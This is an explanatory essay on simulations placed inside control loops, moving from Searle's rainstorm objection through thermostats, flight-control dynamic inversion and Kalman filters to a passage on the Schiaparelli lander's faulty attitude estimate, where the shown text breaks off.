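# Simulations in the control loop: from flight simulators to autopilots and digital twins

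## Simulations, controllers and the rainstorm objection

A computer simulation is a computation whose states track the successive states of some other process, such as a storm, a galaxy or the temperature of a house. Most simulations only inform people. A forecaster, for example, runs a model of the atmosphere and warns the public about rain. Control engineers also connect simulations to instruments that measure a physical process and to devices that act on it, so that the simulation's results change the process it tracks. Some autopilots, many refinery control systems and the "digital twins" of industrial machines work this way. A digital twin is a model that exchanges data automatically with one particular machine. Such systems bear on an old philosophical dispute over whether a simulation of something can ever be a real case of that thing.

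The philosopher Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, takes a simulation to be a computation that solves, exactly or approximately, equations for the dynamics of a target. Each state of the computer corresponds to a state of an idealised model, and each state of the model corresponds to a whole class of states of the target, since the model leaves out most of the detail. Both correspondences preserve order, so if one computer state follows another, the matching states of the target do too. Tracking the target in this way is enough to learn about it, but the parts of the computer need not act on one another as the parts of the target do. Beisbart calls the resulting analogy "extremely thin".

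### Searle's rainstorm

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) contains the best-known statement of the gap between a simulation and what it simulates. Searle wrote that no one supposes a computer simulation of a rainstorm "will leave us all drenched", or that a simulated five-alarm fire will burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone would then suppose that a simulation of understanding understands.

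Searle was attacking a thesis he called strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other cognitive states. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for testing hypotheses about the mind. His main argument against strong AI is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program can never be sufficient for understanding, because the man runs the program without understanding Chinese.

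Searle mentions the rainstorm only near the end, after completing that argument, when he asks why so many people have believed the opposite. He answers that they confuse simulation with duplication, a mistake nobody makes about fires or weather. He adds that nobody expects milk or sugar from a computer that simulates the formal steps of lactation or photosynthesis.

By itself, the remark shows that "this computer simulates X" does not in general imply "X is present", though the implication may still hold for some particular X. Searle himself says that his desk adding machine has calculating capacities, although it has no intentionality, his term for the way mental states are about things. A program that imitates a clerk adding up a column of figures does arrive at the total. Simulating a process therefore seems to reproduce it in some cases but not in others, such as the rainstorm. The simulated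 storm also has no connection to its surroundings, since it takes no readings from a barometer and opens no valve. Searle did consider a computer with a camera and motors, and thought that they added nothing by way of understanding, but his reasons concern understanding in particular. Control is simpler and can be considered first.

### The parts of a control loop

In engineering, to control something is to make it behave as somebody wants. The thing being controlled is called the plant, and it may be a boiler, an aircraft or the air in a room. A sensor turns a physical quantity into a signal, and an actuator turns a signal into a physical effect. The controller reads the measurements and sets the inputs to the plant. University of Illinois lecture slides call the rule that takes sensor signals to actuator signals the control law. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*,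 the opening chapter of a textbook, counts the actuator as part of the plant. Keeping the two separate is more convenient here, because the difference between a room and its heater will matter a lot.

None of these definitions requires a particular material. James Watt's governor of 1788 was purely mechanical and kept a steam engine near a constant speed. Later controllers used compressed air, and most now run as software.

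What makes control work is usually a closed loop, in which the controller's outputs change the plant and the plant's measured response changes the next outputs. Pearson's chapter shows the benefit with a car's cruise control. On the level, one degree of throttle is worth 10 mph, and a hill with a 1% grade costs 5 mph. If *u* is the throttle angle, *w* the grade in per cent and *y* the speed, then

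*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*.

An open-loop controller ignores the speedometer. For a desired speed *r* it simply sets *u* = *r*/10, which is perfect on a flat road and gives 60 mph instead of 65 on the hill. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle from the measured error, *u* = 10(*r* − *y*). Substituting this into the first equation gives

*y* = (100/101)*r* − (5/101)*w*,

so the same hill now costs about 0.05 mph. The price is a small standing error, since the car does about 64.4 mph on the flat. A higher gain (the factor of 10 that multiplies the error) would shrink that error, but once delays enter the picture too much gain makes a loop unstable, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound system squeals. The controller in this example knows nothing about hills. It does well because the world keeps correcting it.

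### A thermostat on a screen and in a room

The household thermostat is the standard example of a closed loop, and it is simple enough to simulate in a few lines. Suppose that a programmer wants to know how a thermostat will behave in a certain house. She writes one piece of code for the house and another for the thermostat. In the house, a running furnace adds 6°F an hour, and heat leaks out at a rate of one tenth of the difference between indoors and outdoors:

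d*T*/d*t* = 6*h* − 0.1(*T* − *T*ₒ),

where *T* is the indoor temperature, *T*ₒ the outdoor temperature, and *h* is 1 when the furnace is on and 0 when it is off. The thermostat code compares *T* with a setpoint, the temperature that the occupants want. It sets *h* to 1 when *T* drops 1°F below the setpoint and to 0 when *T* rises 1°F above it.

In a realistic example from Pearson's chapter, it is 50°F outside and the setpoint jumps from 55°F to 65°F at 6 a.m. With the programmer's numbers, the furnace runs for about two and a quarter hours, until the house reaches 66°F, and then cycles off for 80 minutes and on for 27. The program draws this as a sawtooth curve and finishes a whole day almost at once. The room where the computer stands gets no warmer, apart from the waste heat that any computer gives off. So far, Searle's remark about rainstorms also holds for thermostats.

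Now the programmer deletes the code for the house and leaves the thermostat code unchanged. The thermostat code reads a thermometer on the wall instead of a computed temperature, and its output closes a relay that fires a real furnace instead of setting the variable *h*. The room warms up and stays near 65°F. A visitor who saw only the thermometer, the furnace and the temperature would have no reason to say that the room merely appeared to have a thermostat.

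The timing also has to change. On the screen, simulated hours could pass at any speed, but the connected program has to run in real time. *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017) defines this as running each fixed step of the simulator, including the reading and writing of signals, in the same amount of clock time as the interval it represents. A program that fell behind would switch the furnace in response to a temperature the room no longer had. Åström's (2006) textbook on feedback therefore treats control software as very different from ordinary software, because the physics of the plant and the timing requirements dominate its design.

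In *The digital nature of thermostats*, a post to the Extropy mailing list, Messick (2010) replied to a correspondent called Gordon, who held that a simulation of a scanned analogue thermostat on a computer screen could not regulate the temperature of a room. Messick proposed simulating the bimetallic strip of an old thermostat atom by atom on a supercomputer and connecting the simulation to a temperature sensor and a relay. He said this setup would regulate a real room. A cheap chip that made a single comparison could then replace the supercomputer and regulate the room just as well.

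Gordon and Messick are each right about the arrangement they describe, since Gordon's simulation has no wires and Messick's does. But Messick's supercomputer would also have to simulate the strip atom by atom in real time, which is very difficult. He probably goes too far when he says that the chip's single comparison still simulates the strip, since nobody needs to have designed it to track a strip. The chip may be just a thermostat, though it keeps the room warm under either description.

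### Plant models and controller models

The programmer's code for the house is a plant model, which simulates the thing under control, and the code for the thermostat is a controller model, which simulates the thing that does the controlling. Engineers often combine simulated and real parts when they develop a control system. *Real-Time Simulation in Real-Time Systems* (2019) describes hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a physical controller runs against a simulated plant. Mitsubishi, for instance, simulated a motor to test the real controllers meant for it. The documentation for NI's *LabVIEW Control Design and Simulation Module*, a commercial software package, uses the term rapid control prototyping for the reverse arrangement, in which a simulated or prototype controller runs with an actual plant.

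| Controller | Plant | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | Offline simulation; software-in-the-loop test |
| Simulated or prototype | Real | Rapid control prototyping |
| Real | Simulated | Hardware-in-the-loop test |
| Real | Real | Ordinary operation |

The programmer moved from the first row to the second. It is easy to draw a sweeping moral from her success, namely that a simulation stops being a mere simulation once somebody connects it to the world. That moral runs together two claims:

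- A simulation of a *controller*, connected to suitable sensors and actuators and running in real time, controls.
- A simulation of *any process*, connected in the same way, becomes an instance of that process, that is, a real case of it as opposed to a description or an imitation.

There is good reason to accept the claim about controllers, because a controller is something that stands in a certain causal relation to a plant, and the connected program does. The program can still fail if the furnace is too weak for the coldest day, or if the thermometer hangs next to a fireplace while the study freezes. But a bimetallic strip would fail in the same circumstances, so these failures are not due to the program being a simulation.

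Ramaraj and Sparn (2025), of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, ran something close to the programmer's experiment in *Evaluating Thermostats' Deadbands Using HVAC Hardware-In-the-Loop Experiment for Advanced Control Strategies*. They compared five commercial thermostats, each controlling the same real heat pump over the same simulated summer day. In a sixth run, the laboratory's own software replaced the thermostat, switching the heat pump on and off to keep the temperature within 0.5°C of the setpoint. The heat pump ran for 185 minutes and its condenser used 6.3 kWh, both well within the ranges for the commercial thermostats (168 to 200 minutes and 5.9 to 7.0 kWh). The house was simulated, which limits the evidence, but the heat pump was real and the software did control it.

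Searle need not object to any of this, because one can accept that a device regulates something and still deny that it has beliefs. He ridiculed the computer scientist John McCarthy for writing that thermostats have beliefs, but in the same passage he described the thermostat as something we use to regulate the temperature.

### A simulated house in a real loop

The claim about any process whatever is different, and the other half of the same laboratory rig shows why. In *Validation of HVAC Hardware-In-the-Loop Simulation for Advanced Control Strategies in Smart Homes* (Ramaraj and Sparn, 2022), the plant model simulates an actual house in Sacramento, California, including its walls, windows, weather and household appliances. It runs in real time and updates once a minute. Sensors measure the temperature and flow of the air leaving the real heat pump, and the model uses these measurements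 to compute how the indoor temperature changes. A real thermostat responds to that temperature and switches the heat pump, which closes the loop.

This simulated house has inputs from the physical world and outputs into it, so by any reasonable standard it is as well connected as the programmer's thermostat. Yet when the model computes an indoor temperature of 76°F, the computation alone does not bring any air to 76°F. The thermostat could not respond to a number, so the researchers placed it in a small chamber and controlled the air there to match the computed value. For the same reason, they fitted heaters and cooling coils to the duct that feeds the heat pump. Without this equipment, the simulated house would not warm or cool anything.

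With the equipment in place, the simulation does help warm the chamber. But the chamber is a box of air with its own means of heating, and the simulation only supplies a target for it to follow. The connected plant model is now part of a real controller for a second plant, the chamber, but it is still not a real case of the plant it simulates.

The rig is nevertheless a good substitute for a house when testing a heat pump. Ramaraj and Sparn compared it with measurements from the actual building on three summer days, each with a different cooling schedule. The condenser's energy use differed by 0.4%, 4.8% and 6%, and its running time by 3.2%, 9% and 12%. The rig could replace the house for someone testing a heat pump but not for someone seeking shelter from the heat, so whether it counts as the real thing seems to depend on what it is wanted for.

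So the claim about controllers can be true while the general claim is false. It is still unclear which other processes are like control, where a simulation with the right connections is a real instance of the process, and which are like the warming of a house, where it is not. It is also unclear what fact about a process determines which group it belongs to, and whether engineers could identify that fact for understanding or consciousness.

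The discussion begins with flight, because the same equations of motion can serve a training simulator on the ground and the control system of an aircraft in the air. It then turns to models inside the controller, used first to estimate quantities that no sensor measures and then to try out commands before issuing them. Digital twins and models that machines learn from data extend the same idea. These engineering cases raise some theoretical questions: whether a good controller has to contain a model of the system it controls, whether brains work with such models, whether a model can take over the job of the thing it models, and whether the real effects should be attributed to the computation or to the actuators. Understanding and consciousness come after these questions because the arguments about them depend on the answers.

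## One model of flight in a simulator, a fly-by-wire system and an autopilot

The house rig used software to simulate the house and a separate device to control it. Flight control allows a closer comparison because engineers can use the same equation of motion for both simulation and control. A training simulator uses the equation to simulate the aircraft. A fly-by-wire system, in which a computer sits between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, can use it to help calculate how far those surfaces should move.

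Rolling is the easiest motion to follow. An aircraft rolls when its ailerons, the hinged panels near the wingtips, deflect in opposite directions, so that one wing lifts more than the other. Let *p* be the roll rate in radians per second (a radian is about 57°) and *d* the aileron angle in radians. For an invented aircraft at one speed and height, suppose that

d*p*/d*t* = −2*p* + 10*d*.

The upright d's denote a rate of change and have nothing to do with the ailerons. The term 10*d* is the push from the ailerons. The term −2*p* is damping, which arises because the descending wing meets the air at a steeper angle, gains lift and resists the roll. Real models have more terms. In *Design and flight testing of incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion based control laws*, Grondman, Looye and colleagues (2018) write the rolling moment of a Cessna Citation business jet as a sum of five terms, and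 some of the coefficients vary with speed, altitude and the angle of the wing to the airflow.

### The simulator

A trainee pushes the stick sideways, and the simulator converts this to an aileron angle of 0.1 rad. The computer then solves the equation in time steps of 0.02 seconds. If the roll rate starts at zero, the initial acceleration is 1 rad/s², so the roll rate after one step is 0.02 rad/s. Damping then reduces the acceleration to 0.96 rad/s², and the next step brings the roll rate to 0.0392 rad/s. The roll rate levels off at 0.5 rad/s, where −2*p* cancels 10*d*. The simulator adds up the roll rate over time to get the bank angle and tilts the horizon on the screen to match, so the motion exists only as numbers and a picture.

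Some simulators move. *Motion-Based Flight Simulator Usage for F-35 Control Law Development* (Tallant, 2005) describes three weeks of tests in which eight pilots made about 1,360 runs in NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator. Grondman and colleagues put their pilot in a pod on the end of an industrial robot arm, with a virtual-reality headset for the view. In these machines the output of the flight model drives motors, and the pilot feels real accelerations. Like the small chamber in the house rig, the pod has its own machinery, and the model only sets the target.

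### The same equation in reverse

Now put the equation on board a real aircraft. An autopilot is holding a bank angle, the aircraft is 0.5 rad short of it, and a gyroscope shows that it is already rolling the right way at 0.2 rad/s. The autopilot multiplies the bank error by a gain of 2 and subtracts twice the roll rate, so that the roll slows down as the wings approach the target:

2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 rad/s².

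This is a demand for a roll acceleration, and an aileron actuator can only move to an angle. The fly-by-wire law makes the conversion. It puts the demanded 0.6 where d*p*/d*t* stood in the equation and solves for the aileron:

*d* = (0.6 + 2*p*)/10 = (0.6 + 0.4)/10 = 0.1 rad.

The number 0.1 was the input to the simulator, and here it is the output and moves a piece of metal.

| Job | In | Out | Source of the roll rate |
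|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Aileron angle, from the trainee's stick | Roll rate and bank angle, on a screen | The equation |
| Autopilot | Wanted bank angle, measured bank angle and roll rate | Demanded roll acceleration | A gyroscope |
| Fly-by-wire law | Demanded roll acceleration, measured roll rate | Aileron angle, sent to an actuator | A gyroscope |

The last column matters as much as the reversal. The simulator has to calculate each roll rate from the one before it, because there is no aircraft to measure. The flight computer takes a new measurement from the aircraft on every cycle and solves the equation again. Strictly speaking, it uses the flight model without running it forward as a simulation. Other systems, described in the next section, do run a model forward in flight to estimate quantities that no sensor measures.

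Engineers call this method dynamic inversion. If the equation is exactly right, the damping term drops out, since

d*p*/d*t* = −2*p* + 10 × (demand + 2*p*)/10 = demand.

The aircraft then rolls with the acceleration the autopilot commands, and its path to the new bank angle depends only on the two gains. With both gains set to 2, an aircraft that starts with no roll overshoots the target by about 4% and then settles.

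### The F-35's onboard model

The Lockheed Martin F-35 fighter uses dynamic inversion. Nixon (2004), in *Flight Control Law Development for the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, set out the scheme while the company was still developing the aircraft. He writes the equations of motion with three matrices. *A* describes how the aircraft moves if the controls stay still, *B* describes how strongly each control acts, and *C* picks out the quantities that the pilot commands. With *x* for the state of the aircraft and *u* for the control settings, the law is

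*u* = (*CB*)⁻¹(desired acceleration − *CAx*).

In the roll example *A* is −2, *B* is 10 and *C* is 1, and the formula reduces to the sum above.

Nixon's design separates the flying qualities from the physics. A block called the regulator converts the pilot's stick input into a desired acceleration. For roll, it subtracts the measured roll rate from the commanded one and divides by a time constant chosen by the designer, so the aircraft reaches 63% of the commanded rate after one time constant. The onboard model supplies the aerodynamics, engine and mass of the particular airframe. Lockheed Martin could therefore use one control-law structure for the conventional, carrier and vertical-landing versions of the aircraft.

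Bosworth and Enns (2014), in *Nonlinear Multivariable Flight Control*, confirm that the production F-35 uses the method and that its computer carries out the inversion on every pass through the control loop. The inversion gives the rolling, pitching and yawing moments that would produce the desired path. A further calculation divides those moments among the control surfaces and the steerable engine thrust, since many combinations would have the same effect. When the X-38, a NASA crew-return vehicle, changed shape during design, the engineers could update the control law by changing only the onboard model. Bosworth and Enns also report that the method cut one-off development costs by a factor of four to eight. But Enns, of Honeywell, developed the method, and the article was written as a "success story" and gives no breakdown of the saving.

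The engine controls also use a version of the method. In hover, too little air flows over the wings for the ailerons to do much, so the propulsion system has to produce all or most of the forces and moments that control the aircraft. According to Fuller (2010), an inversion algorithm that keeps the engine within its operating limits made hover possible.

### When the model is wrong

Exact cancellation needs an exact model. Suppose the real ailerons are weaker than in the onboard equation, with a coefficient of 8 instead of 10. The computer still sends 0.1 rad, but the aircraft accelerates at −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4 rad/s² instead of 0.6. The autopilot still reaches the right bank angle, only more slowly, because it keeps commanding acceleration as long as an error remains. But a pilot who commands a steady roll rate of 0.5 rad/s gets only 0.44, with a time constant of a quarter of a second. An integrator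 can fix this by adding up the remaining error over time and moving the aileron until the error is gone. It can't fix a larger mistake such as crossed aileron cables, which would make every correction increase the error.

Miller's *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* describes a modified F/A-18 fighter that NASA flew in late 2010. Its control law contained simplified aerodynamic tables taken from the aircraft's own simulator. In flight, the tail surfaces produced less pitching motion than the tables implied, and Miller could reproduce the difference by assuming that the tables overstated the tail's effect by 10 to 20%. The pilots found the aircraft more sluggish in pitch than they had expected. An integrator removed the discrepancy in slow manoeuvres but not in quick ones. Miller thought the error too small to justify correcting the tables.

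The same law assumed that the aircraft never slipped sideways through the air, so it followed yaw commands poorly. The pilots could still fly coordinated turns because the bare airframe is stable in yaw, meaning it tends to straighten itself. Miller acknowledges that the evidence is thin. It comes from six flights by three pilots, about five hours in all. The pilots could hand control back to the F/A-18's standard system at any time.

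Another remedy is to use less of the model. In incremental dynamic inversion, the computer measures the roll acceleration and corrects the present aileron angle by whatever would close the gap to the demand:

change in *d* = (demanded acceleration − measured acceleration)/10.

In the weak-aileron example, the aileron is at 0.1 rad, the measured acceleration is 0.4 and the demand is 0.6. The computer adds 0.02 rad. If the roll rate has barely changed, the acceleration rises to 0.56, and the next correction adds 0.004 rad. The aileron converges to 0.125 rad, the correct deflection for the real aircraft, although the computer still has the wrong coefficient. The control law omits the damping term because the measured acceleration already includes its effect. *Improving Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Robustness Using Robust Control in Aerial Robotics* (2025) attributes the method's tolerance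 of modelling errors to this omission.

Grondman and colleagues compared the two kinds of inversion on the Citation. Their flight model came from an earlier version of the aircraft, and its force and moment coefficients were off by 7 to 13% from the measured ones. In simulations with deliberately bad parameters, ordinary inversion let the bank angle drift by up to 1.4° in a sideslip, and the incremental law held it more closely. They write that their flight tests proved the incremental law clearly better, but the flight results they report are much less decisive, so most of the evidence for it comes from the simulations. In flight, both laws followed roll commands with overshoots of about 1°. Ordinary inversion oscillated somewhat during a simulated engine failure, though its cautious settings may have been responsible. The incremental law also passes noise from the measured accelerations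 to the actuators, which may wear them out.

### Autopilots that leave the model on the ground

The roll example hides a shortcut. Write *e* for the bank error and put the autopilot's rule, 2*e* − 2*p*, into the inverted equation:

*d* = (2*e* − 2*p* + 2*p*)/10 = 0.2*e*.

With these particular numbers the roll rate cancels, so a box that multiplied the bank error by 0.2 would send the ailerons exactly the same commands as the autopilot and the inversion law together. An engineer would need the −2 and the 10 to calculate the 0.2 before the flight, but the box would contain neither number.

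For many autopilots, the designer uses a flight model to choose the gains, tests them in simulation, and installs only the gains. The right gains change with the flight conditions. At 70% of the original speed, the ailerons have about half their former effect and damping falls to about 70% of its former value, so the equation becomes roughly d*p*/d*t* = −1.4*p* + 5*d*. To get the same response, the box would now need *d* = 0.4*e* − 0.12*p*. The designer therefore uses a method called gain scheduling, which repeats the calculation for a range of speeds and heights and stores the results in a table, and the flight computer looks up the gains as conditions change.

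Bosworth and Enns describe gain scheduling as the usual practice before dynamic inversion, and Grondman and colleagues found in 2018 that most flight control still used classical methods. Kumtepe (2022) points out that the design guarantees nothing about the conditions between the points in the table. The two approaches can be combined, as in Nixon's development process for the F-35, which also took gains from linear models that engineers analysed on the ground.

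An autopilot that uses a table of gains runs no simulation in flight, because the table has no state that follows the state of the aircraft. The pilot would still notice no difference between the box that multiplies by 0.2 and the computer that solves the equation. A later section considers whether the gains amount to a hidden model of the aircraft.

### A real flight computer and a simulated aircraft

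Before engineers use a flight computer in an aircraft, they test it with hardware in the loop, like the thermostats in the house rig. The flight computer runs its final software, while a second computer, the bench, solves the equations of motion and produces the electrical signals that the aircraft's sensors would send.

In one cycle of the roll example, the bench computes a roll rate of 0.2 rad/s and a bank error of 0.5 rad and sends the corresponding signals to the flight computer, which returns an aileron command of 0.1 rad. The bench puts that command into the equation and gets an acceleration of 0.6 rad/s². After 0.02 seconds it sends signals for a roll rate of 0.212 rad/s and a bank error of 0.496 rad, and the flight computer commands 0.0992 rad. Because the flight computer receives the same kinds of signal as it would in the air, the test can expose faults in timing, wiring and software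 that a purely simulated controller might not have.

Engineers can simulate all of an aircraft or only parts of it. Evans and Schilling (1984), in *The Role of Simulation in the Development and Flight Test*, report that a NASA project on a remotely piloted aircraft called HiMAT used four simulations, with different amounts of real hardware, for design, flight qualification, pilot training and flight planning. Norlin, in *Flight Simulation Software at NASA Dryden Flight Research Center*, describes a single software package that could run by itself, with a pilot, or with flight hardware.

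At the far end of this range is the "iron bird", a rig that includes the real actuators. The one for NASA's F-8 Digital Fly-By-Wire project began as a retired F-8 fighter. NASA's *Flight Simulators* describes how engineers connected its cockpit to a digital simulation of flight and supplied hydraulic and electrical power from the ground, at the points where the engine-driven supplies would have entered. More recently, engineers ran this kind of test on an aircraft itself, the X-59, an experimental quiet supersonic jet. In *NASA's X-59 jet takes 'flight' without leaving the ground* (2025), the lead avionics engineer, Yohan Lin, says the idea was to make the aircraft's systems "function as if it is flying". The engineers switched on most of the systems but left the engine off. The flight computer moved the control surfaces in response to simulated changes of speed and altitude, and the team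 injected failures to see whether the system and the pilot could cope.

Miller's team compared its F/A-18 bench with flight in detail, which makes it a useful check on how much such a bench can show. The research computer delayed the pitch and roll commands by 0.0125 seconds. The bench accounted for this delay well, and in roll it was almost indistinguishable from the aircraft. But all three pilots disliked one feature of the real aircraft that nobody had mentioned in the simulator. In a full roll the nose unloaded, and the pilot became light in his seat while upside down, a sensation the bench could not produce. Miller concluded that simulation, despite its good numbers, had missed most of what the short flight programme taught the team.

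### Why a wired flight model is not an aircraft

The F-8 rig had a stick, hydraulics and working actuators, all connected to a running model of flight, and most of it had once been an aeroplane. It stayed on the laboratory floor, which is a problem for the view that enough wiring turns a simulation into the thing it simulates. Whether the program or the hydraulics moved the control surfaces is a separate question, discussed later, but the rig did not fly in either case.

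A defender of wiring could reply that the rig lacked only the right connections. If engineers gave the rig working wings, an engine and fuel, and it took off, the air would produce the roll rate that the model used to compute, and a gyroscope could measure it. The model would no longer stand in for the aircraft. If the engineers kept it on board, they could use it to help choose the aileron angle or check the sensors, and in either case it would be part of the controller.

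Inversion makes the mismatch clearer. The onboard equation describes an airframe that resists rolling, with a damping term of −2*p*. The computer uses the equation to cancel that term, so the aircraft under control does not roll as the equation describes. The pilot feels less of the behaviour the model describes as the model becomes more accurate. Engineers can also use such a control law to make one aircraft handle like another. A later section discusses this stronger candidate for a model that becomes what it models.

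Like the programmer's thermostat code, the control law, by contrast, can move from a simulated plant to a real one without changing what it does. Nixon reports that the same F-35 control code ran in an offline simulation, in a simulator with pilots and on the aircraft's own computer hardware on a test bench.

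## State observers and Kalman filters: a running model corrected by measurement

In the roll example, a gyroscope measured the roll rate on every cycle, but controllers often need quantities that no instrument measures, such as the temperature deep inside a furnace wall or the tilt of a spacecraft falling towards a planet. The controller can then run a true simulation inside the loop, keeping a plant model in step with the real plant, correcting it with the available measurements, and using its values for the rest. The model's values form the state estimate, the controller's current best figure for the condition of the plant.

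### A copy of the plant's equations

Suppose the aircraft's roll gyroscope fails and only the bank-angle instrument works. The autopilot still needs the roll rate, since the roll-rate terms no longer cancel when the aircraft slows down. It could calculate the rate from successive bank readings, but small errors in the readings would cause large errors in the rate. If two readings 0.02 seconds apart are each wrong by 0.002 rad, in opposite directions, the calculated roll rate is wrong by 0.2 rad/s, which is equal to the aircraft's roll rate in the example.

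David Luenberger published a better method in 1964. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, describes his observer as "an internal simulation of the plant" with a correction proportional to the error in its predictions. Write *b* for the measured bank angle and put a hat on each estimated quantity. At the original speed, an observer for the rolling aircraft could be

d*b̂*/d*t* = *p̂* + 8(*b* − *b̂*)

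d*p̂*/d*t* = −2*p̂* + 10*d* + 9(*b* − *b̂*).

Without the bracketed terms, these are the aircraft's own equations, and the computer feeds them the same aileron angle *d* that it sends to the aircraft. The bracket is the difference between the measured bank and the predicted bank. It corrects both the bank and the roll rate, because an aircraft that has banked further than predicted has probably been rolling faster than predicted.

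Subtracting the observer's equations from the aircraft's shows how the errors behave. With *r* = *b* − *b̂* and *s* = *p* − *p̂*, the aileron terms cancel and

d*r*/d*t* = *s* − 8*r*, d*s*/d*t* = −2*s* − 9*r*.

Both errors shrink toward zero. Say the aircraft is rolling at 0.2 rad/s when the observer starts, and the observer's initial estimates are the correct bank angle and a roll rate of zero. The error in the roll rate then falls to 0.04 rad/s after half a second and 0.005 rad/s after a second. The autopilot can use *p̂* almost as if the gyroscope still worked.

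Setting the 8 and the 9 to zero leaves an ordinary simulation running at the same time as the flight. Its roll rate would still converge to the true value, because damping removes the difference, but its bank angle would stay wrong by 0.1 rad, nearly 6°, for the rest of the flight. In the University of Washington lecture slides *Observers and Observer State FB*, Chen calls this an open-loop observer and warns that such observers "look simple but do not work in practice". Disturbances make their estimates wrong, and if the plant is unstable the error grows without limit.

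The correction also reduces the errors caused by a faulty model. Suppose the real ailerons have a coefficient of 8, the observer's model uses 10, and the pilot holds the ailerons at 0.1 rad. The uncorrected simulation overestimates the roll rate by 0.1 rad/s, so its bank angle error grows by 0.1 rad every second. With the correction, the roll rate is still 0.064 rad/s too high, but the bank angle error stops growing at 0.008 rad. According to *The Structure of Robust Observers*, a NASA report, an observer can tolerate small errors in its parameters only if its observation error drives it.

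The method works only if the available readings carry information about the missing quantity. A system is observable if its state can be worked out from a record of its inputs and sensor readings over some period. Bank readings make the roll rate observable, since aircraft that roll at different rates soon have different bank angles. A gyroscope alone does not make the bank angle observable, because it gives identical readings for a level aircraft and for one banked at 20° if both roll at the same rate. According to the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems*, every observable system has an observer whose estimate converges on the true state. Lecture notes from Purdue University state that the designer can choose how fast the error decays if and only if the system is observable.

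### Weighing the prediction against the reading

Larger correction factors make the error in the estimate decay faster, but they also let more of the sensor's error into the estimate. Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, gave a way to calculate the best compromise. His method, the Kalman filter, keeps an estimate of each quantity and a variance, which is the average squared error expected in that estimate.

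In the simplest case, a filter tracks the position of a vehicle on a straight road. Its current estimate is 100 m with a variance of 4 m², so the typical error is about 2 m. The model assumes a speed of 10 m/s. The filter takes two steps each second.

1. **Predict.** The model moves the position on by 10 m, to 110 m. The filter adds 1 to the variance for whatever the model leaves out, such as gusts of wind. Engineers call this addition process noise. The variance of the prediction is 5.
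2. **Update.** A position sensor, also with a variance of 5, reads 113 m. The gain is the prediction's share of the total variance, 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5. The filter moves the estimate by that fraction of the 3 m discrepancy, to 110 + 0.5 × 3 = 111.5 m. The variance falls to (1 − 0.5) × 5 = 2.5.

The new estimate is better than either the prediction or the reading alone, and a little algebra shows why 0.5 is the right gain. For any gain *K*, the error of the result is (1 − *K*) times the prediction's error plus *K* times the sensor's. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the result is

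(1 − *K*)² × 5 + *K*² × 5,

which is smallest at *K* = 0.5. With a gain of 0, the estimate would be 110 m and the sensor would have no effect. The filter would then be a free-running simulation, with a variance that rises by 1 every second. With a gain of 1, the estimate would be 113 m, exactly what the sensor reads, and the prediction would drop out. The variance is 5 in both cases.

In the next second, the filter predicts 121.5 m with a variance of 3.5, and the gain falls to 0.41. If the sensor keeps sending readings, the gain settles at about 0.36 and the variance after each update at about 1.8. The gain depends only on the variances, not on the measured values, so the designer can calculate every gain before the vehicle moves.

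The argument for the gain uses only the variances of the errors and their independence. *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter* (2024) collects statements from the literature that seem to restrict the filter to errors with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, and reports that engineers often reject the filter because of this apparent restriction. Assuming Gaussian errors gives a stronger guarantee. In *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*, the 1961 paper that extended the method to continuous time, Kalman and Bucy looked for the best estimate among those that combine the readings linearly, and noted that if the noise is Gaussian, no other kind of estimate does better. The filter has since spread well beyond engineering, and some neuroscientists use it as a model of how the brain keeps track of the body.

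### Overconfident filters

Kalman and Bucy listed a "sufficiently accurate model" among their assumptions and called that assumption quite basic. The variance a filter calculates is correct only if the model and the noise figures are correct, but the filter produces a variance even when they are wrong.

Suppose the designer of the road filter is certain of the 10 m/s and sets the process noise to zero. Each reading now lowers the variance and nothing raises it, so after 100 seconds the gain is about 0.01. Then a headwind slows the vehicle to 9 m/s. A minute later the vehicle is 60 m behind where the model alone would put it. The filter has corrected only 11 m of this, so its estimate is 49 m too far ahead, while its variance implies a typical error of 18 cm. Engineers call this divergence. With a process noise of 1, the same headwind would leave the estimate less than 2 m ahead.

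Overstating the process noise is a less dangerous mistake. The gain stays close to 1, so the estimate jumps around with the sensor's errors, and the typical error rises from 1.3 m towards 2.2 m.

Software can check for divergence by comparing the filter's predictions with the readings. In the headwind case, they differ by about 20 times the amount expected from the filter's own figures. The check only detects the conflict, so someone still has to decide in advance how the software should respond. It can't detect errors in an unobservable quantity, because no reading gives information about that quantity. Those errors accumulate, as in an uncorrected simulation.

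### The loss of Schiaparelli

On 19 October 2016 the European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars because its software acted on a state estimate that was badly wrong. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the agency's inquiry. Like the road filter, the lander's software combined a running estimate with sensor readings, though it was more complicated.

No instrument measured the lander's tilt directly during the descent. The software started with an attitude (the craft's orientation in space) that it had determined from the Sun before entering the atmosphere, then updated it by adding up the rotation rates from the gyroscopes. These readings advanced the estimate but did not correct it. Late in the descent, a radar altimeter was to measure the distance to the ground. Because the radar beam might be slanted, the software would multiply this distance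 by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get the altitude.

The parachute opened at 14:45:23, at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung hard beneath it. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018) report in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* that the gyroscopes could measure at most 187.5° per second and that one of them stayed at that limit for a second. During that second, the software calculated attitude as if the lander were turning steadily at the limiting rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165°, which put the lander almost upside down. The real lander soon settled to swings of less than 3°.

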